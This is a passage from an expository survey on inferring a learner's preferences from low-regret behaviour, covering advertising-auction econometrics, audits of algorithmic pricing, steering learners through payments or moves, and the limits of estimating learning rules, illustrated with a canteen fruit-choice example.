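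The learner's trial period might help the observer infer her preferences, but only if he knows more about how she learns. Guo and colleagues note that counting how often she tried each option is enough to rank the options if she drops the worst ones soonest. But if she explored and then committed to one fruit, she tried the fruits she rejected, such as apples and pears, about equally often, whichever of them she liked better. The observer could find out how much he has to pay her to eat a few pears, but he would then be intervening as well as watching.

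If she had followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.46 and valued the three fruits at 10, 7 and 0, she would have kept taking an apple about one day in five and a pear about one day in 125. The manager would then know to order apples.

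## Do changing prices or payoffs narrow the possible rewards?

When the woman in the canteen took a free banana every day, the observer could conclude only that no other fruit was better. He can learn more if she has to give something up for the banana. Suppose that over 100 days, a banana costs 1 coin on half the days and 5 coins on the other half, while apples stay free. She takes a banana when it costs 1 coin and an apple when a banana costs 5. Let d be the number of coins by which she values a banana above an apple.

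If she did at least as well as someone who always takes apples, the bananas she bought were worth their price, so d is at least 1. If she also did at least as well as someone who always takes bananas, the ones she skipped weren't worth 5 coins, so d is at most 5. If she is allowed an average regret of 0.2 coins a day, d can be anywhere from 0.6 to 5.4. If the price had stayed at 1 coin and she had bought a banana every day, the observer would have a lower limit on d but no upper limit.

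The prices also let him reject the reward under which all fruit is worth the same to her (d = 0). No limit on regret could exclude that reward while the fruit was free. With the prices, if d were 0, she would have paid 1 coin every other day for no benefit, losing 0.5 coins a day on average. If she preferred apples, with a d of −3, she would have lost 2 coins a day.

All this assumes that she cares about coins, and cares about them equally every day. If she cared about neither fruit nor money, she would have no regret whatever she bought. The observer can put limits on what a banana is worth to her because he already knows one part of her reward, the value she places on money.

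### Bids for clicks

*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) infers what bidders in an auction want by assuming only that they have low regret. Economists have usually assumed a Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder's strategy is a best reply to everyone else's. The paper studies the auctions that search engines use to sell advertising space. An advertiser's bid is the most she can be charged for a click. The search engine multiplies each bid by a score for that advertiser and ranks the ads on the page by the product. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks her ad, and the price is the smallest bid that would have kept her position.

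Let v be what a click is worth to her, which the observer doesn't know. Her payoff is v times the number of clicks, minus what she pays. For any alternative bid b′, let ΔP(b′) be how many more clicks she would have had if she had always bid b′, and ΔC(b′) how much more she would have paid. Her regret is at most ε if

$$v\,\Delta P(b') \;\le\; \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every alternative bid } b'$$

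The *rationalizable set* contains every pair of v and ε that satisfies all of these inequalities. On a graph with v and ε as its axes, each inequality holds in a half-plane, the region on one side of a straight line. The rationalizable set is where all these half-planes overlap.

Suppose an advertiser varies her bids for a week, and the search engine then works out what each of three fixed bids would have brought her. All figures are per 100 searches.

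| Bid | Clicks | Cost | What it implies about v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual bids | 10 | $14 | |
| Always $1 | 6 | $4 | v ≥ 2.50 − ε/4 |
| Always $3 | 14 | $22 | v ≤ 2.00 + ε/4 |
| Always $5 | 16 | $29 | v ≤ 2.50 + ε/6 |

By always bidding $1, she would have lost 4 clicks and saved $10, or $2.50 for each lost click. If she had no regret about not doing this, a click is worth at least $2.50 to her. By always bidding $3, she would have gained 4 clicks for $8, so if she had no regret about that either, a click is worth at most $2. No value satisfies both conditions, so she must have some regret. (Perhaps she bid high on days when clicks were expensive.) The possible values depend on how much regret we allow:

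| Regret allowed per 100 searches | Possible values of a click |
|---|---|
| $0 | none |
| $1 | $2.25 |
| $2 | $2.00 to $2.50 |
| $4 | $1.50 to $3.00 |
| $10 | $0 to $4.17 |

At each level of regret, the possible values form a single range without gaps, because the set is convex. To prove this, take two pairs (v₁, ε₁) and (v₂, ε₂) in the set and a weight λ between 0 and 1. Multiply the inequality for the first pair by λ and the one for the second by 1 − λ, and add them:

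$$\bigl(\lambda v_1 + (1-\lambda)v_2\bigr)\,\Delta P(b') \;\le\; \Delta C(b') + \lambda\varepsilon_1 + (1-\lambda)\varepsilon_2$$

The weighted average of the two pairs therefore satisfies the inequality for every b′, so it is also in the set.

The cost term makes it possible to bound the size of v. If clicks were free, ΔC would be zero for every bid and each inequality would become v ΔP(b′) ≤ ε. With no regret allowed (ε = 0), a value of $2 would satisfy these inequalities exactly when a value of $200 did. Because clicks cost money, and extra clicks cost more at some bids than at others, the observer can compare v with several known prices.

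### What the observer has to know

Nekipelov and colleagues' method requires the observer to know the advertiser's bids and to be able to calculate the clicks and costs for bids the advertiser never made. A search engine can do this because it knows the rules, the scores and everyone else's bids, which it holds fixed in the calculation. It can rerun a random sample of the auctions instead of all of them. With a sample of N auctions, the error in the estimated set shrinks roughly like the cube root of 1/N, almost as fast as for a method that assumes equilibrium.

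The advertiser's reward must also have a very simple form. Its only unknown is a number, v, which stays the same all week, and a dollar always counts the same. She gets no extra pleasure from seeing her advertisement at the top of the page. Nekipelov and colleagues warn that in other games the rationalizable set can have any shape.

Budgets can remove the upper limit on v. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos, 2017) applied the method to estate agents who bid for advertising space on the property website Zillow. Most of them had a small budget and spent all of it. Many different bids would have cost such an agent the same in total, so ΔC is zero for all of them. If none of these bids would have won her more views, her regret is zero whether a view is worth $1 or $1,000 to her. Similarly, a woman in the canteen who spends her last 10 coins on bananas shows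 that they are worth at least their price to her, but she might have paid far more if she had had the money.

When the learner has more than one unknown value, the observer needs prices that change. In *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents*, Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019) study a learner with a separate unknown value for each option. The options' costs change from round to round, and both the learner and the observer see them before she chooses. They point out that if the costs never changed, an observer could predict her choice by naming the option she had picked most often. This no longer works if an option's cost rises sharply.

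They also compare her with the best choice at each round's prices, a more demanding standard than the best fixed option, and this narrows the possible values a good deal. Suppose the price of a banana varies evenly between 0 and 6 coins, and the woman buys one whenever it costs less than 3. Then d can be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 if she only has to do as well as someone who always takes the same fruit, but it must be 3 if she has to make the best choice at each day's price. Even if her average regret by this second standard is 0.01 coins a day, d must be between about 2.65 and 3.35.

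Alaei and colleagues' observer keeps every list of values that is consistent with her choices and a limit f(T) on her total regret over T rounds. In each round he predicts the option that is best under the largest share of these lists. If he acted on his predictions, his own total regret would be at most a constant times

$$k^4\,\bigl(f(T)+1\bigr)\log T$$

where k is the number of options. This is a loose bound, since k⁴ is already 81 for three fruits, but he achieves it without seeing any of her rewards.

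The theorem guarantees good predictions, but the inferred values may still be wrong. If pears have always cost more than she would pay, her choices put an upper limit on what a pear is worth to her but can't show whether she likes pears at all. Someone who can change the prices could learn more by lowering the price of pears. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) similarly uses payments to learn the preferences of no-regret players.

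### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues tried their method on a week of data from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They chose nine accounts, all from one industry, whose owners changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, and so probably used bidding software. Each account contained many listings, each with its own advertisement and bid. For each listing, the researchers picked the value that minimized the advertiser's regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

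On average, the advertisers bid about 60% of the inferred value of a click. Bidding below value is sensible in this kind of auction because a lower position can save more money than the lost clicks are worth. For almost 30% of the listings in an account, the regret was practically zero at some value of a click. For the others, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

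The researchers suggest that bids had settled on the listings with almost no regret, and that companies were still learning how to bid on many of the others. For instance, bids were still rising on one listing with high regret. But high regret may also mean that the model is wrong. In a few listings, the inferred value was below the average bid, and the researchers suspect that the real value had changed during the week. Nobody outside the companies knew what a click was worth to them, so these data can't show whether the estimates were right.

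### A test with known values

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) could check their estimates of players' values because they had chosen those values themselves. They put 120 people into groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions, one per second, and players could change their bids at any time. The players competed for five advertising positions, and each player was randomly assigned a value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. Half of the groups used Bing's kind of auction, and the other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which bidding one's true value is always best.

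The players never settled into an equilibrium. They changed their bids more often as the session went on, even in the auction where they could simply have bid their value. But their regret fell over time, as the method assumes.

Nisan and Noti then estimated each player's value from the second half of the session, choosing the value that gave the smallest regret. In the auction that Bing uses, the typical error was 25.5% of the true value. Two methods that assume equilibrium had errors of 28.9% and 30.6%, and only the second was statistically significantly worse than the regret method. In the other auction, the regret method's error was 23.4%, the same as from averaging each player's bids. The weaker assumption therefore did not reduce accuracy, but none of the methods was very accurate.

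All the methods did worst on the players with the lowest values. In the second half, players with a value of 45 earned within 6% of what the best fixed bid would have brought them. Players with a value of 21 lost more than half of what they could have earned, because they bid too much. In Bing's kind of auction, the low-regret method overestimated their value by 37% on average. The players received their values at random, so differences in skill or character can't explain this.

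Nisan and Noti argue that low-value players overbid because sensible bids keep leaving them in the worst positions, so they get frustrated and try to win anyway. They call this overbidding irrational. But the bids would also fit a reward that included more than coins. If these players enjoyed beating the others, a click may really have been worth more than 21 to them. Jalaly and colleagues note that Zillow's estate agents could leave if they were frustrated, unlike people paid to take part in an experiment.

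### Picking one value

The assumption of low regret gives the observer a range of values for each level of regret. To get a single estimate, he has to add another assumption, such as that the true value is the one with the least regret. The advertiser in the example had a regret of at least $1 per 100 searches. The observer can't tell from her bids whether it was exactly $1, in which case a click is worth $2.25 to her, or $4, in which case a click may be worth $3. Jalaly and colleagues point out that the choice of measure matters too. Dividing regret by potential earnings, as Nekipelov and colleagues did for Bing, favours larger values because they increase potential earnings. Jalaly and colleagues therefore use absolute regret, and note that the result is only a lower limit on the bidder's actual regret.

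An example from Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, shows how the least-regret value can mislead. A player repeatedly chose between two actions, Up and Down, while an opponent chose Left or Right. Down paid 9 or 10, depending on the opponent. Up paid x if the opponent chose Left and nothing otherwise. The player chose Down 89% of the time, and the opponent chose Left 68% of the time. The average regret per round depends on what we assume x to be:

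| Assumed x | Regret |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 13 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 1.47 |

Among whole numbers, 13 gives the least regret, but the true x was 10. Regret rises slowly below 13 and steeply above it. A player who sometimes makes small mistakes is therefore more likely to have an x somewhat below 13 than one above it. Nisan and Noti use this by averaging all the possible values and giving less weight to those with more regret:

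$$\hat v = \frac{\sum_v v\, e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Reg}(v)}}{\sum_v e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Reg}(v)}}$$

With λ = 3, the estimate for this player is 10.2. In the advertising experiment, the new method reduced the typical error from 8.0 to 5.1 coins in Bing's kind of auction and from 6.3 to 4.2 in the other. Guessing the average of the five values, 33, for every player would have given an error of about 8.5 coins, only slightly worse than the least-regret method's 8.0 in the first auction.

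The new method also requires assumptions, since the observer has to choose λ, which expresses how strongly people avoid regret, and the range of values to average over. With λ close to zero, the estimate is just the average of the values the observer considered possible beforehand. Nisan and Noti found that a wide range of λ worked well in their data, but they could check this only because they knew the true values.

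*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a survey of the field, still presents the least-regret value as "a reasonable way to identify one point". It also reports that in 2021 Noti and Syrgkanis used related methods to predict how advertisers would bid when conditions such as the supply of advertising space changed, and that these predictions were better than those of classical methods. That is good evidence that the methods can forecast bids, but two different values can lead to the same forecast.

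### Testing for regret when costs are unknown

Regulators have a related problem when sellers let algorithms set their prices, because the algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed auditing each seller's record of prices and sales. A seller who competes picks the most profitable price given what the others do, so her regret should be low.

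The audit uses a stricter kind of regret, *swap regret*, which measures how much more she would have earned by replacing each price with a better one every time she charged it. Comparing her only with the best single price isn't enough. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market where two sellers both do as well as they would have with any fixed price, yet charge above competitive prices in a constant share of rounds.

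The audit also covers prices that a seller never charges. The regulator can't know how much she would have sold at those prices, so the audit assumes the largest sales consistent with the record. Since sales can't rise with the price, this equals her sales at the next lower price she might have charged. She passes only if her regret is low even on this assumption.

A seller's regret also depends on her costs, which the regulator may not know. The audit therefore calculates her regret for every cost in a plausible range and uses the lowest result. As long as her true cost is in the range, this figure can't exceed her true regret, so uncertainty about costs can't make an honest seller fail the audit, though it can let a dishonest one pass.

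Suppose that, given the other sellers' prices, a seller who charges p sells to a share 1 − p of the customers. If each sale costs her c, her most profitable price is (1 + c)/2, which is 0.55 when c is 0.1. If she charges 0.65 to keep prices high, she has regret at her true cost of 0.1, but 0.65 is the most profitable price for a seller whose cost is 0.3. She therefore passes the regulator's test if the regulator considers a cost of 0.3 plausible.

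Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. Sellers with a true cost of 0.1 used Q-learning, and their prices settled above the competitive level. The audit detected their regret when the range of possible costs was narrow and accurate. When the range included 0.3, their regret looked low enough to pass.

Nekipelov and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that regret is low and inferring the value. The regulator can't infer the cost that way, because he is trying to find out whether regret is low. A competitive seller with high costs and an uncompetitive one with low costs can leave the same record, just as the banana-lover and the apple-lover did. Hartline and colleagues recommend that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the particular market. They also suggest requiring companies that supply pricing algorithms to log the costs that sellers enter.

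## Can an observer who intervenes recover the reward?

An observer with old auction records has only the prices that happened to occur. But the canteen manager can change how he runs the canteen, or pay the woman to take one fruit instead of the other, and watch how she responds.

Two papers from 2025 study observers like him, and both assume only that the learner has no regret. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, let the observer change only his own moves in a game with the learner. They find that in general he can't learn her payoffs well enough to reach his target. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, let the observer pay the learner, and show that he can then recover her payoffs up to a constant, whichever no-regret algorithm she uses. (The two Zhangs are different people.)

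### An opponent who can change only his own moves

Suppose the manager decides each morning whether to serve lunch in the garden or the hall. The woman orders a banana or an apple without knowing his choice. He knows what he earns from each combination of place and fruit, but not what each is worth to her.

His target is the *Stackelberg value*, the most he could earn per day if he fixed the share of garden days and she then chose the order that is best for her. If he knows her payoffs, he can get as close to this value as he likes. Theorem 1 of Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar shows that this can fail if he doesn't know them. There are two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs, and whatever method the observer uses, some no-regret learner keeps him below his target by a constant amount per round in one of them.

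With one constant in the proof set to 0.1, the two games look like this:

| | Lunch in the garden | Lunch in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Manager earns from a banana | 0 | 1 |
| Manager earns from an apple | 0 | 0.1 |
| Banana is worth to the first woman | 0 | 0 |
| Apple is worth to the first woman | 0.1 | 1 |
| Banana is worth to the second woman | 1 | 0 |
| Apple is worth to the second woman | 0 | 1 |

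The first woman is always better off with an apple, so the manager does best by serving every lunch in the hall, which earns him 0.1 a day. The second woman wants a banana in the garden and an apple in the hall. If he serves slightly more than half of the lunches in the garden, at random, her best order is a banana every day, and he earns almost 0.5 a day.

Suppose either woman would order an apple every day. For his method to do well against the first woman, he has to serve nearly every lunch in the hall. He sees the same orders from the second woman, so he also serves her nearly every lunch in the hall, and earns about 0.1 a day instead of almost 0.5. She has no regret, because she wants an apple when she eats in the hall.

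The proof needs one more step, because a no-regret learner has to keep its regret small against every opponent. If the manager moved lunch to the garden permanently, the second woman would have large regret if she kept ordering apples. So she tracks how far his earnings have fallen behind 0.1 a day, and switches to a standard no-regret algorithm once the shortfall passes a limit. The limit is √(T g(T)), where g(T) bounds the shortfall of his method against the first woman and grows more slowly than T. His shortfall rarely reaches this limit when he uses that method, so she rarely switches. The limit also grows more slowly than T, which keeps her own regret small.

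She has to know his method to set the limit. The theorem therefore shows that no method works against every no-regret learner. It doesn't show that any learner in common use would defeat him, or that her payoffs are impossible to learn. If he gave up on his earnings and served three quarters of all lunches in the garden, always ordering apples would give the second woman half a unit a day less than always ordering bananas, and she would have to change her orders. But he learns little from a short experiment on someone who only has to do well over the whole period.

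Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar point to an earlier result suggesting that the observer can reach his target if the woman does well within every long stretch of days. He may still learn slowly, because she carries her past experience from one experiment into the next. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes games in which an opponent needs only a moderate number of rounds if the learner has low swap regret, but exponentially many if she is *mean-based*. A mean-based learner rarely picks an option whose total past payoff is well below that of the best option.

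A prediction of the learner's payoffs is of limited help to her opponent. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether he can profit from such a prediction when it is accurate and still have no regret when it is wrong. He can do both when each player has two moves and the learner does well in every long stretch of play. For example, he can test a prediction that she switches to bananas once 70% of lunches are in the garden by trying 65% and 75% and seeing whether her orders differ. In larger games, no method gives both guarantees against every no-regret learner. They also find games in which checking a prediction takes about as much interaction as working out the answer without it.

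### Learners who reveal their payoffs

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar then give two kinds of learner whose payoffs the observer can recover, because he knows something about how they update.

The first learner has two options and follows an *ascent* rule. After each round, she moves her choice probabilities in a direction that would have earned her more against the opponent's last move, unless she was already choosing the best option. Suppose she prefers a banana by 2 units in the garden and an apple by 3 units in the hall. If the manager makes half of the lunches garden lunches, she shifts towards apples. At 75%, and then at 62.5%, she shifts towards bananas. He keeps halving the interval, and after ten trials he knows to within a tenth of a percentage point that she is indifferent at 60%. Her preference is therefore one and a half times as strong in the hall as in the garden, but he doesn't learn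 the size of either preference in units. Whether a similar search works for a learner with more than two options is an open question.

The second kind of learner uses *stochastic mirror ascent*. She shifts her probabilities towards options with higher payoffs, while a function called the *regularizer* keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones. In one common version, the log-odds between two options change by the step size times the difference in payoff. If the manager knows that her step size is 0.1, and serving lunch in the hall raises her log-odds of ordering an apple over a banana by 0.1, then an apple there is worth 1 unit more to her than a banana. The payoffs she reacts to may be noisy, and she may add noise on purpose to hide them, but he can average the noise away by repeating the same move. He then does the same in the garden. He has to know both the regularizer and the step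 sizes, and he has to see her probabilities as well as her orders.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, also let the observer choose his moves to learn the reward. Their learner doesn't need to learn, because she knows the observer's mix of moves in each round, and she responds by Boltzmann choice with a known β. They prove that watching her respond to a single mix can leave her reward too uncertain to act on, even with unlimited data. For instance, if half of the lunches are in the garden, the second woman orders each fruit half the time, and so does a woman who doesn't care about fruit. If every lunch is in the garden and β = 1, the second woman orders bananas 73% of the time, while the indifferent woman still orders them 50% of the time.

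At each step, the algorithm picks the mix expected to be most informative. After K rounds, the loss from acting on the inferred reward is on the order of 1/√K, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. As with mirror ascent, the observer succeeds because he knows the formula that turns the demonstrator's payoffs into choices.

### Paying the learner

Zhang, Chen and colleagues don't need such a formula. They assume that each option is worth between 0 and 1 to the learner, and that any payment for choosing it adds to that value one for one. The learner chooses before she sees that round's payments.

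Suppose a banana is worth 0.7 to her and an apple 0.3. The manager might try to find the difference by searching for the payment at which she starts taking apples. This works if she responds only to the current payment, but a learner also responds to earlier ones. Say she takes whichever fruit would have given her more in total so far. If he pays 1 coin for an apple for 100 days, apples get ahead by 0.6 a day, or 60 in all. If he then lowers the payment to 0.2, bananas are better by 0.2 a day and take 300 days to catch up. She keeps taking apples during those 300 days, so he concludes that 0.2 coins is enough to make up the difference. She has no regret in that time, because apples are still the best single choice over all the days so far.

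Zhang, Chen and colleagues have the observer play a different game. The learner tries to get as much as possible, counting both fruit and payments, and the manager tries to keep her total as low as possible. His only restriction is that the payments for the two fruits are never negative and always add up to 2 coins. If he pays 1 for each, she can take bananas and get 1.7. If he pays 0.8 for a banana and 1.2 for an apple, she gets 1.5 whichever she takes. Any other split makes one of the fruits worth more than 1.5. His best payments are therefore

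$$p(a) = 1.5 - u(a)$$

where u(a) is what fruit a is worth to her. Apart from the constant, the equilibrium payment is the negative of her utility.

The manager doesn't know u, but he can still find these payments. Each day he lowers the payment for a fruit in proportion to how likely she was to take it, and then adjusts both payments so that they add up to 2 again. With two fruits, this means

$$p_{t+1}(a) = p_t(a) - \eta\left(x_t(a) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

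where x_t(a) is her probability of taking fruit a on day t, and η is his step size. Suppose η is 0.1, and she again takes whichever fruit would have given her more so far, starting with a banana:

| Day | Payment for a banana | Payment for an apple | Banana's advantage that day | Banana's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.0 |
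| 7 | 0.70 | 1.30 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 1.40 | −0.4 | 0 |

The payments reach the right values on day 5 and then overshoot, because bananas still have their early lead. The average over all nine days is exactly right, at 0.8 for a banana and 1.2 for an apple, so the manager uses the average payments and not the latest ones. Her slowness to respond makes the payments swing, but the swings cancel over a long period.

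We can bound his error if her regret over T days is at most C√T. On average, neither fruit would then have given her more than C/√T above what she got. The manager's rule has a regret guarantee of its own. Paying 0.8 and 1.2 throughout would have held her to 1.5 a day, and with η = √(2/T) she gets at most √2/√T more than that on average. If p̄(a) is the average payment for fruit a, then u(a) + p̄(a) is at most 1.5 + (C + √2)/√T. The sums for the two fruits add up to 3, so neither can be too low by more than the same amount:

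$$\bigl|\,u(a) + \bar p(a) - 1.5\,\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{C+\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

With C = 1, about 580 days are enough to get the value of each fruit right to within 0.1, and about 2,300 days to within 0.05. The experiment costs him about a coin a day. For m options and an error of at most ε, Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed is at most proportional to

$$\frac{m^3 + C^2 m^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

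They also show that no method can succeed in fewer than C²/(4ε²) rounds in general. With fewer rounds, a learner could act as if an apple were worth ε more to her than it is and still keep within her regret bound. Nobody could distinguish her from a learner who really values apples that much.

Searching for the right payment can work if the learner starts afresh with each new payment. The canteen manager might use a different colour of tray for each one. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* develops this method for learners who keep separate experience for each signal. At each step, the observer tests two payments. If the manager knows only that she values a banana between 0 and 1 more than an apple, he tries paying 0.25 for an apple on blue trays and 0.75 on red ones, for 256 days each if C is 1. In at least one of the tests, she is sure to give a clear answer by taking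 apples on at least three quarters of the days or at most one quarter. The number of rounds is proportional to mC²/ε², which for large m is lower than the earlier bound. But the method depends on her not carrying over what she learned from blue trays to red ones, which seems a strong assumption to make about a person.

When several learners affect each other's payoffs, Zhang, Chen and colleagues also use signals. The observer pays all but one learner 2 coins each to stick to a given action. The payoffs of their options differ by at most 1 coin, so they almost always comply, and the observer can study the remaining learner as if she were alone.

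### Why payment helps

An opponent who can change only his moves cannot change the units of the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that if a record has low regret under one set of payoffs, it also has low regret when we multiply all the payoffs by a positive number, or add the same amount to the payoffs of all her options against a given move. The manager therefore cannot learn from the second woman's low regret alone whether she cares a little or a lot about matching her fruit to the place.

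By paying the demonstrator, the observer adds a reward of known size and sign to the unknown one. If the demonstrator is indifferent between a banana and an apple with 0.4 coins added, she values the banana 0.4 coins more than the apple. Observers of advertising auctions used prices in the same way.

Besides payment, the two results differ in the observer's goal and in how much regret they allow the learner. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar require the observer to reach his target while he learns, and allow the learner's regret to grow at any rate slower than T. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give their main guarantee for an observer who only wants to learn, and for regret of at most C√T. They also show that he can then use what he has learned to steer her, with an average shortfall on the order of 1/T^{1/4}. According to Handina and colleagues, an opponent limited to his own moves can also come close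 to his target in many games if the learner's regret stays low throughout, although he may need exponentially many rounds.

### When the payment misleads

If a coin is worth κ units to the woman instead of 1, she is indifferent when the payment for an apple exceeds the payment for a banana by 0.4/κ coins. When κ is one half, the manager finds a difference of 0.8 coins. This is correct in coins but would mislead him if he compared her with a colleague who cares more about money.

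If coins are worth nothing to her, κ is zero and no payment makes her indifferent. She keeps taking bananas, and the payments move to their limits of 0 for a banana and 2 for an apple. He therefore estimates that a banana is worth 2 coins more than an apple. Since he assumed that no two options differ by more than 1, he can tell that something is wrong. But he can't tell whether she loves bananas more than he thought possible, doesn't care about money, or finds it insulting to be paid for eating fruit, because she would make the same choices in each case.

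An apple-lover who corrects her enjoyment is harder to detect. Suppose an apple is worth 0.7 to her and a banana 0.3. Before she learns from a piece of fruit, she adds 0.4 to her enjoyment of a banana and subtracts 0.4 from her enjoyment of an apple, but she counts coins at face value. She then responds to every possible payment exactly as the banana-lover does. The average payments again approach 0.8 for a banana and 1.2 for an apple, and the manager concludes that she prefers bananas.

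For her, though, a banana with its payment is worth 1.1 and an apple with its payment is worth 1.9. She takes each about half the time and gets 1.5 a day on average, so she loses 0.4 a day compared with always taking apples. She is not a no-regret learner, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. Changing the payments won't reveal this to the manager. The payments give him a unit for measuring her preference, but he still has to assume that she learns to get what she wants.

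A regret bound that is too optimistic can also mislead him. Suppose he assumes that C is 1 and stops after 580 days, but C is really 10. The guarantee then allows an error of almost 0.5 in the value of each fruit, and an error of a little over 0.2 is enough to make him rank apples first. People playing for money sometimes have high regret, as the low-value bidders in Nisan and Noti's auctions did. To find a realistic bound for the woman, he would need to watch her in tasks where he already knows what she wants.

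### Choosing the environment

In Amin and Singh's setup, the observer changes what the agent's actions lead to, rather than offering payments or making moves in a game. He assumes that she acts optimally in each new environment. If he can set the transitions as he likes, a few simple choices are enough to recover her reward.

The observer first looks for the state the demonstrator likes best. He pairs the states and lets her either stay where she is or move to the other state in the pair. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. With 16 states, he needs four experiments to find the best state and another four to find the worst. He gives the best state a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0.

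For each remaining state, he offers her a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability q and to the worst otherwise. If she stays, the state is worth at least q, and if she gambles, at most q. He can search for the right q in all the states at once, so seven more experiments determine every reward to within 1/128. In general, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the error he accepts. The best and worst states provide the unit here, as the transfer of coins did for the canteen manager.

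Real experimenters can rarely set the transitions at will, so Amin and Singh also give an algorithm for an observer who has to choose from a fixed list of environments, such as mazes with different walls. It always picks the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the rewards still possible. It rules out almost as much as the best possible plan while needing only a logarithmic factor more experiments. In their simulations, one square of a 10-by-10 grid was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. An observer who saw the agent's full policy in just one maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square on average, even with the best of many mazes and settings.

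All of this assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. An agent with the opposite reward who always picks what she likes least would behave the same way in every environment, so the observer could not tell the two apart. Smaller mistakes can also mislead the observer. Suppose a state is worth 0.5 to the demonstrator, but she treats a 60% chance as if it were 50%. She then stays in that state until the gamble offers the best state with a probability above 60%, and the observer concludes that her current state is worth 0.6.

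## Can the learning rule be estimated separately?

An observer who knew that the demonstrator treats a 60% chance as if it were 50% could correct for that error. So he might first study how she learns and chooses in tasks where he already knows what she wants, then use what he finds to infer her reward in other tasks. Or he might watch many people who learn in the same way, hoping to work out their common learning rule once he has seen enough of them.

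### Many learners with one rule

Watching many people isn't enough if he knows none of their rewards. Suppose everyone in the canteen follows the same learning rule L, and person i has the reward R_i. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of the possible rewards, which puts a reward σ(R) in the place of each reward R. Now define a second rule, L′, that undoes the relabelling before it does anything else:

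$$L'(R,h) = L\bigl(\sigma^{-1}(R),\,h\bigr), \qquad\text{so}\qquad L'\bigl(\sigma(R_i),\,h\bigr) = L(R_i,\,h)$$

If every demonstrator has the relabelled reward and follows L′, they all behave exactly as before after every history h, no matter how many demonstrators there are.

Assuming that everyone shares a learning rule excludes some explanations. The indifferent rule, for example, can't explain why some colleagues drift towards bananas and others towards apples. If two people with the same rule would act differently after the same history, their rewards must differ. The observer can therefore group people by taste, but he can't tell which taste each group has. If σ reverses every sign, the same behaviour fits an explanation in which everyone learns to take what they like least.

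A learning rule that uses only the received rewards can undo fewer relabellings. Suppose σ swaps the values of apples and bananas. A woman whose first piece of fruit is a banana can't undo the swap, because she would need to know what an apple is worth to her and she hasn't tasted one yet. But she can undo a relabelling that changes each fruit's value separately, such as adding 3 to the value of every apple and subtracting 3 from the value of every banana. If everyone in the canteen corrects their enjoyment as the apple-lover does, their records will be consistent with one another, but the observer will still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

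Knowing some of the rewards helps more. Let d be the number of units by which someone values a banana above an apple. Suppose the observer knows that d is −3, 0 and 3 for three colleagues, who end up taking bananas on 20%, 50% and 80% of days. The observer then wants to estimate d for a new colleague who has the same rule and settles at 70%.

- If the log-odds of taking a banana are 0.46 times d, her d is 1.8.
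- If they are 0.46 times d³/9, which equals d at −3, 0 and 3, her d is 2.5.
- If the first formula holds except that the rule exchanges 1.8 and −1.8, her d is −1.8 and she prefers apples.

All three rules fit the three known colleagues equally well. As long as different rewards lead to different behaviour, each known reward fixes the relabelling σ at one point, because σ must map that reward to itself. Between those points, only the observer's assumptions about the rule constrain σ. Two known colleagues are enough to determine the rule if he assumes that the log-odds are a straight line in d, but no finite number is enough if he allows any rule.

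Most of us would reject the third rule at once, and a preference for simple explanations justifies doing so. That preference couldn't separate a reward from its reverse when all rewards were unknown. Here, the colleagues whose rewards we know rule out a general reversal, and a rule with an exception at exactly 1.8 takes longer to describe. Exceptions that are easy to describe are more worrying. For example, someone may learn one way when she plays for an experimenter's points and another way when she chooses her lunch.

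### Learning a planner from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this approach on planners. They give the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline. We are sure that she wanted to finish on time, so we can learn how she plans from her failure. An observer with the wrong model of her planning might conclude that she enjoys working through the night, and might then make more work for her.

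Shah and colleagues have the observer assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. They point out that this does not rule out the reversed reward, so they also assume either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

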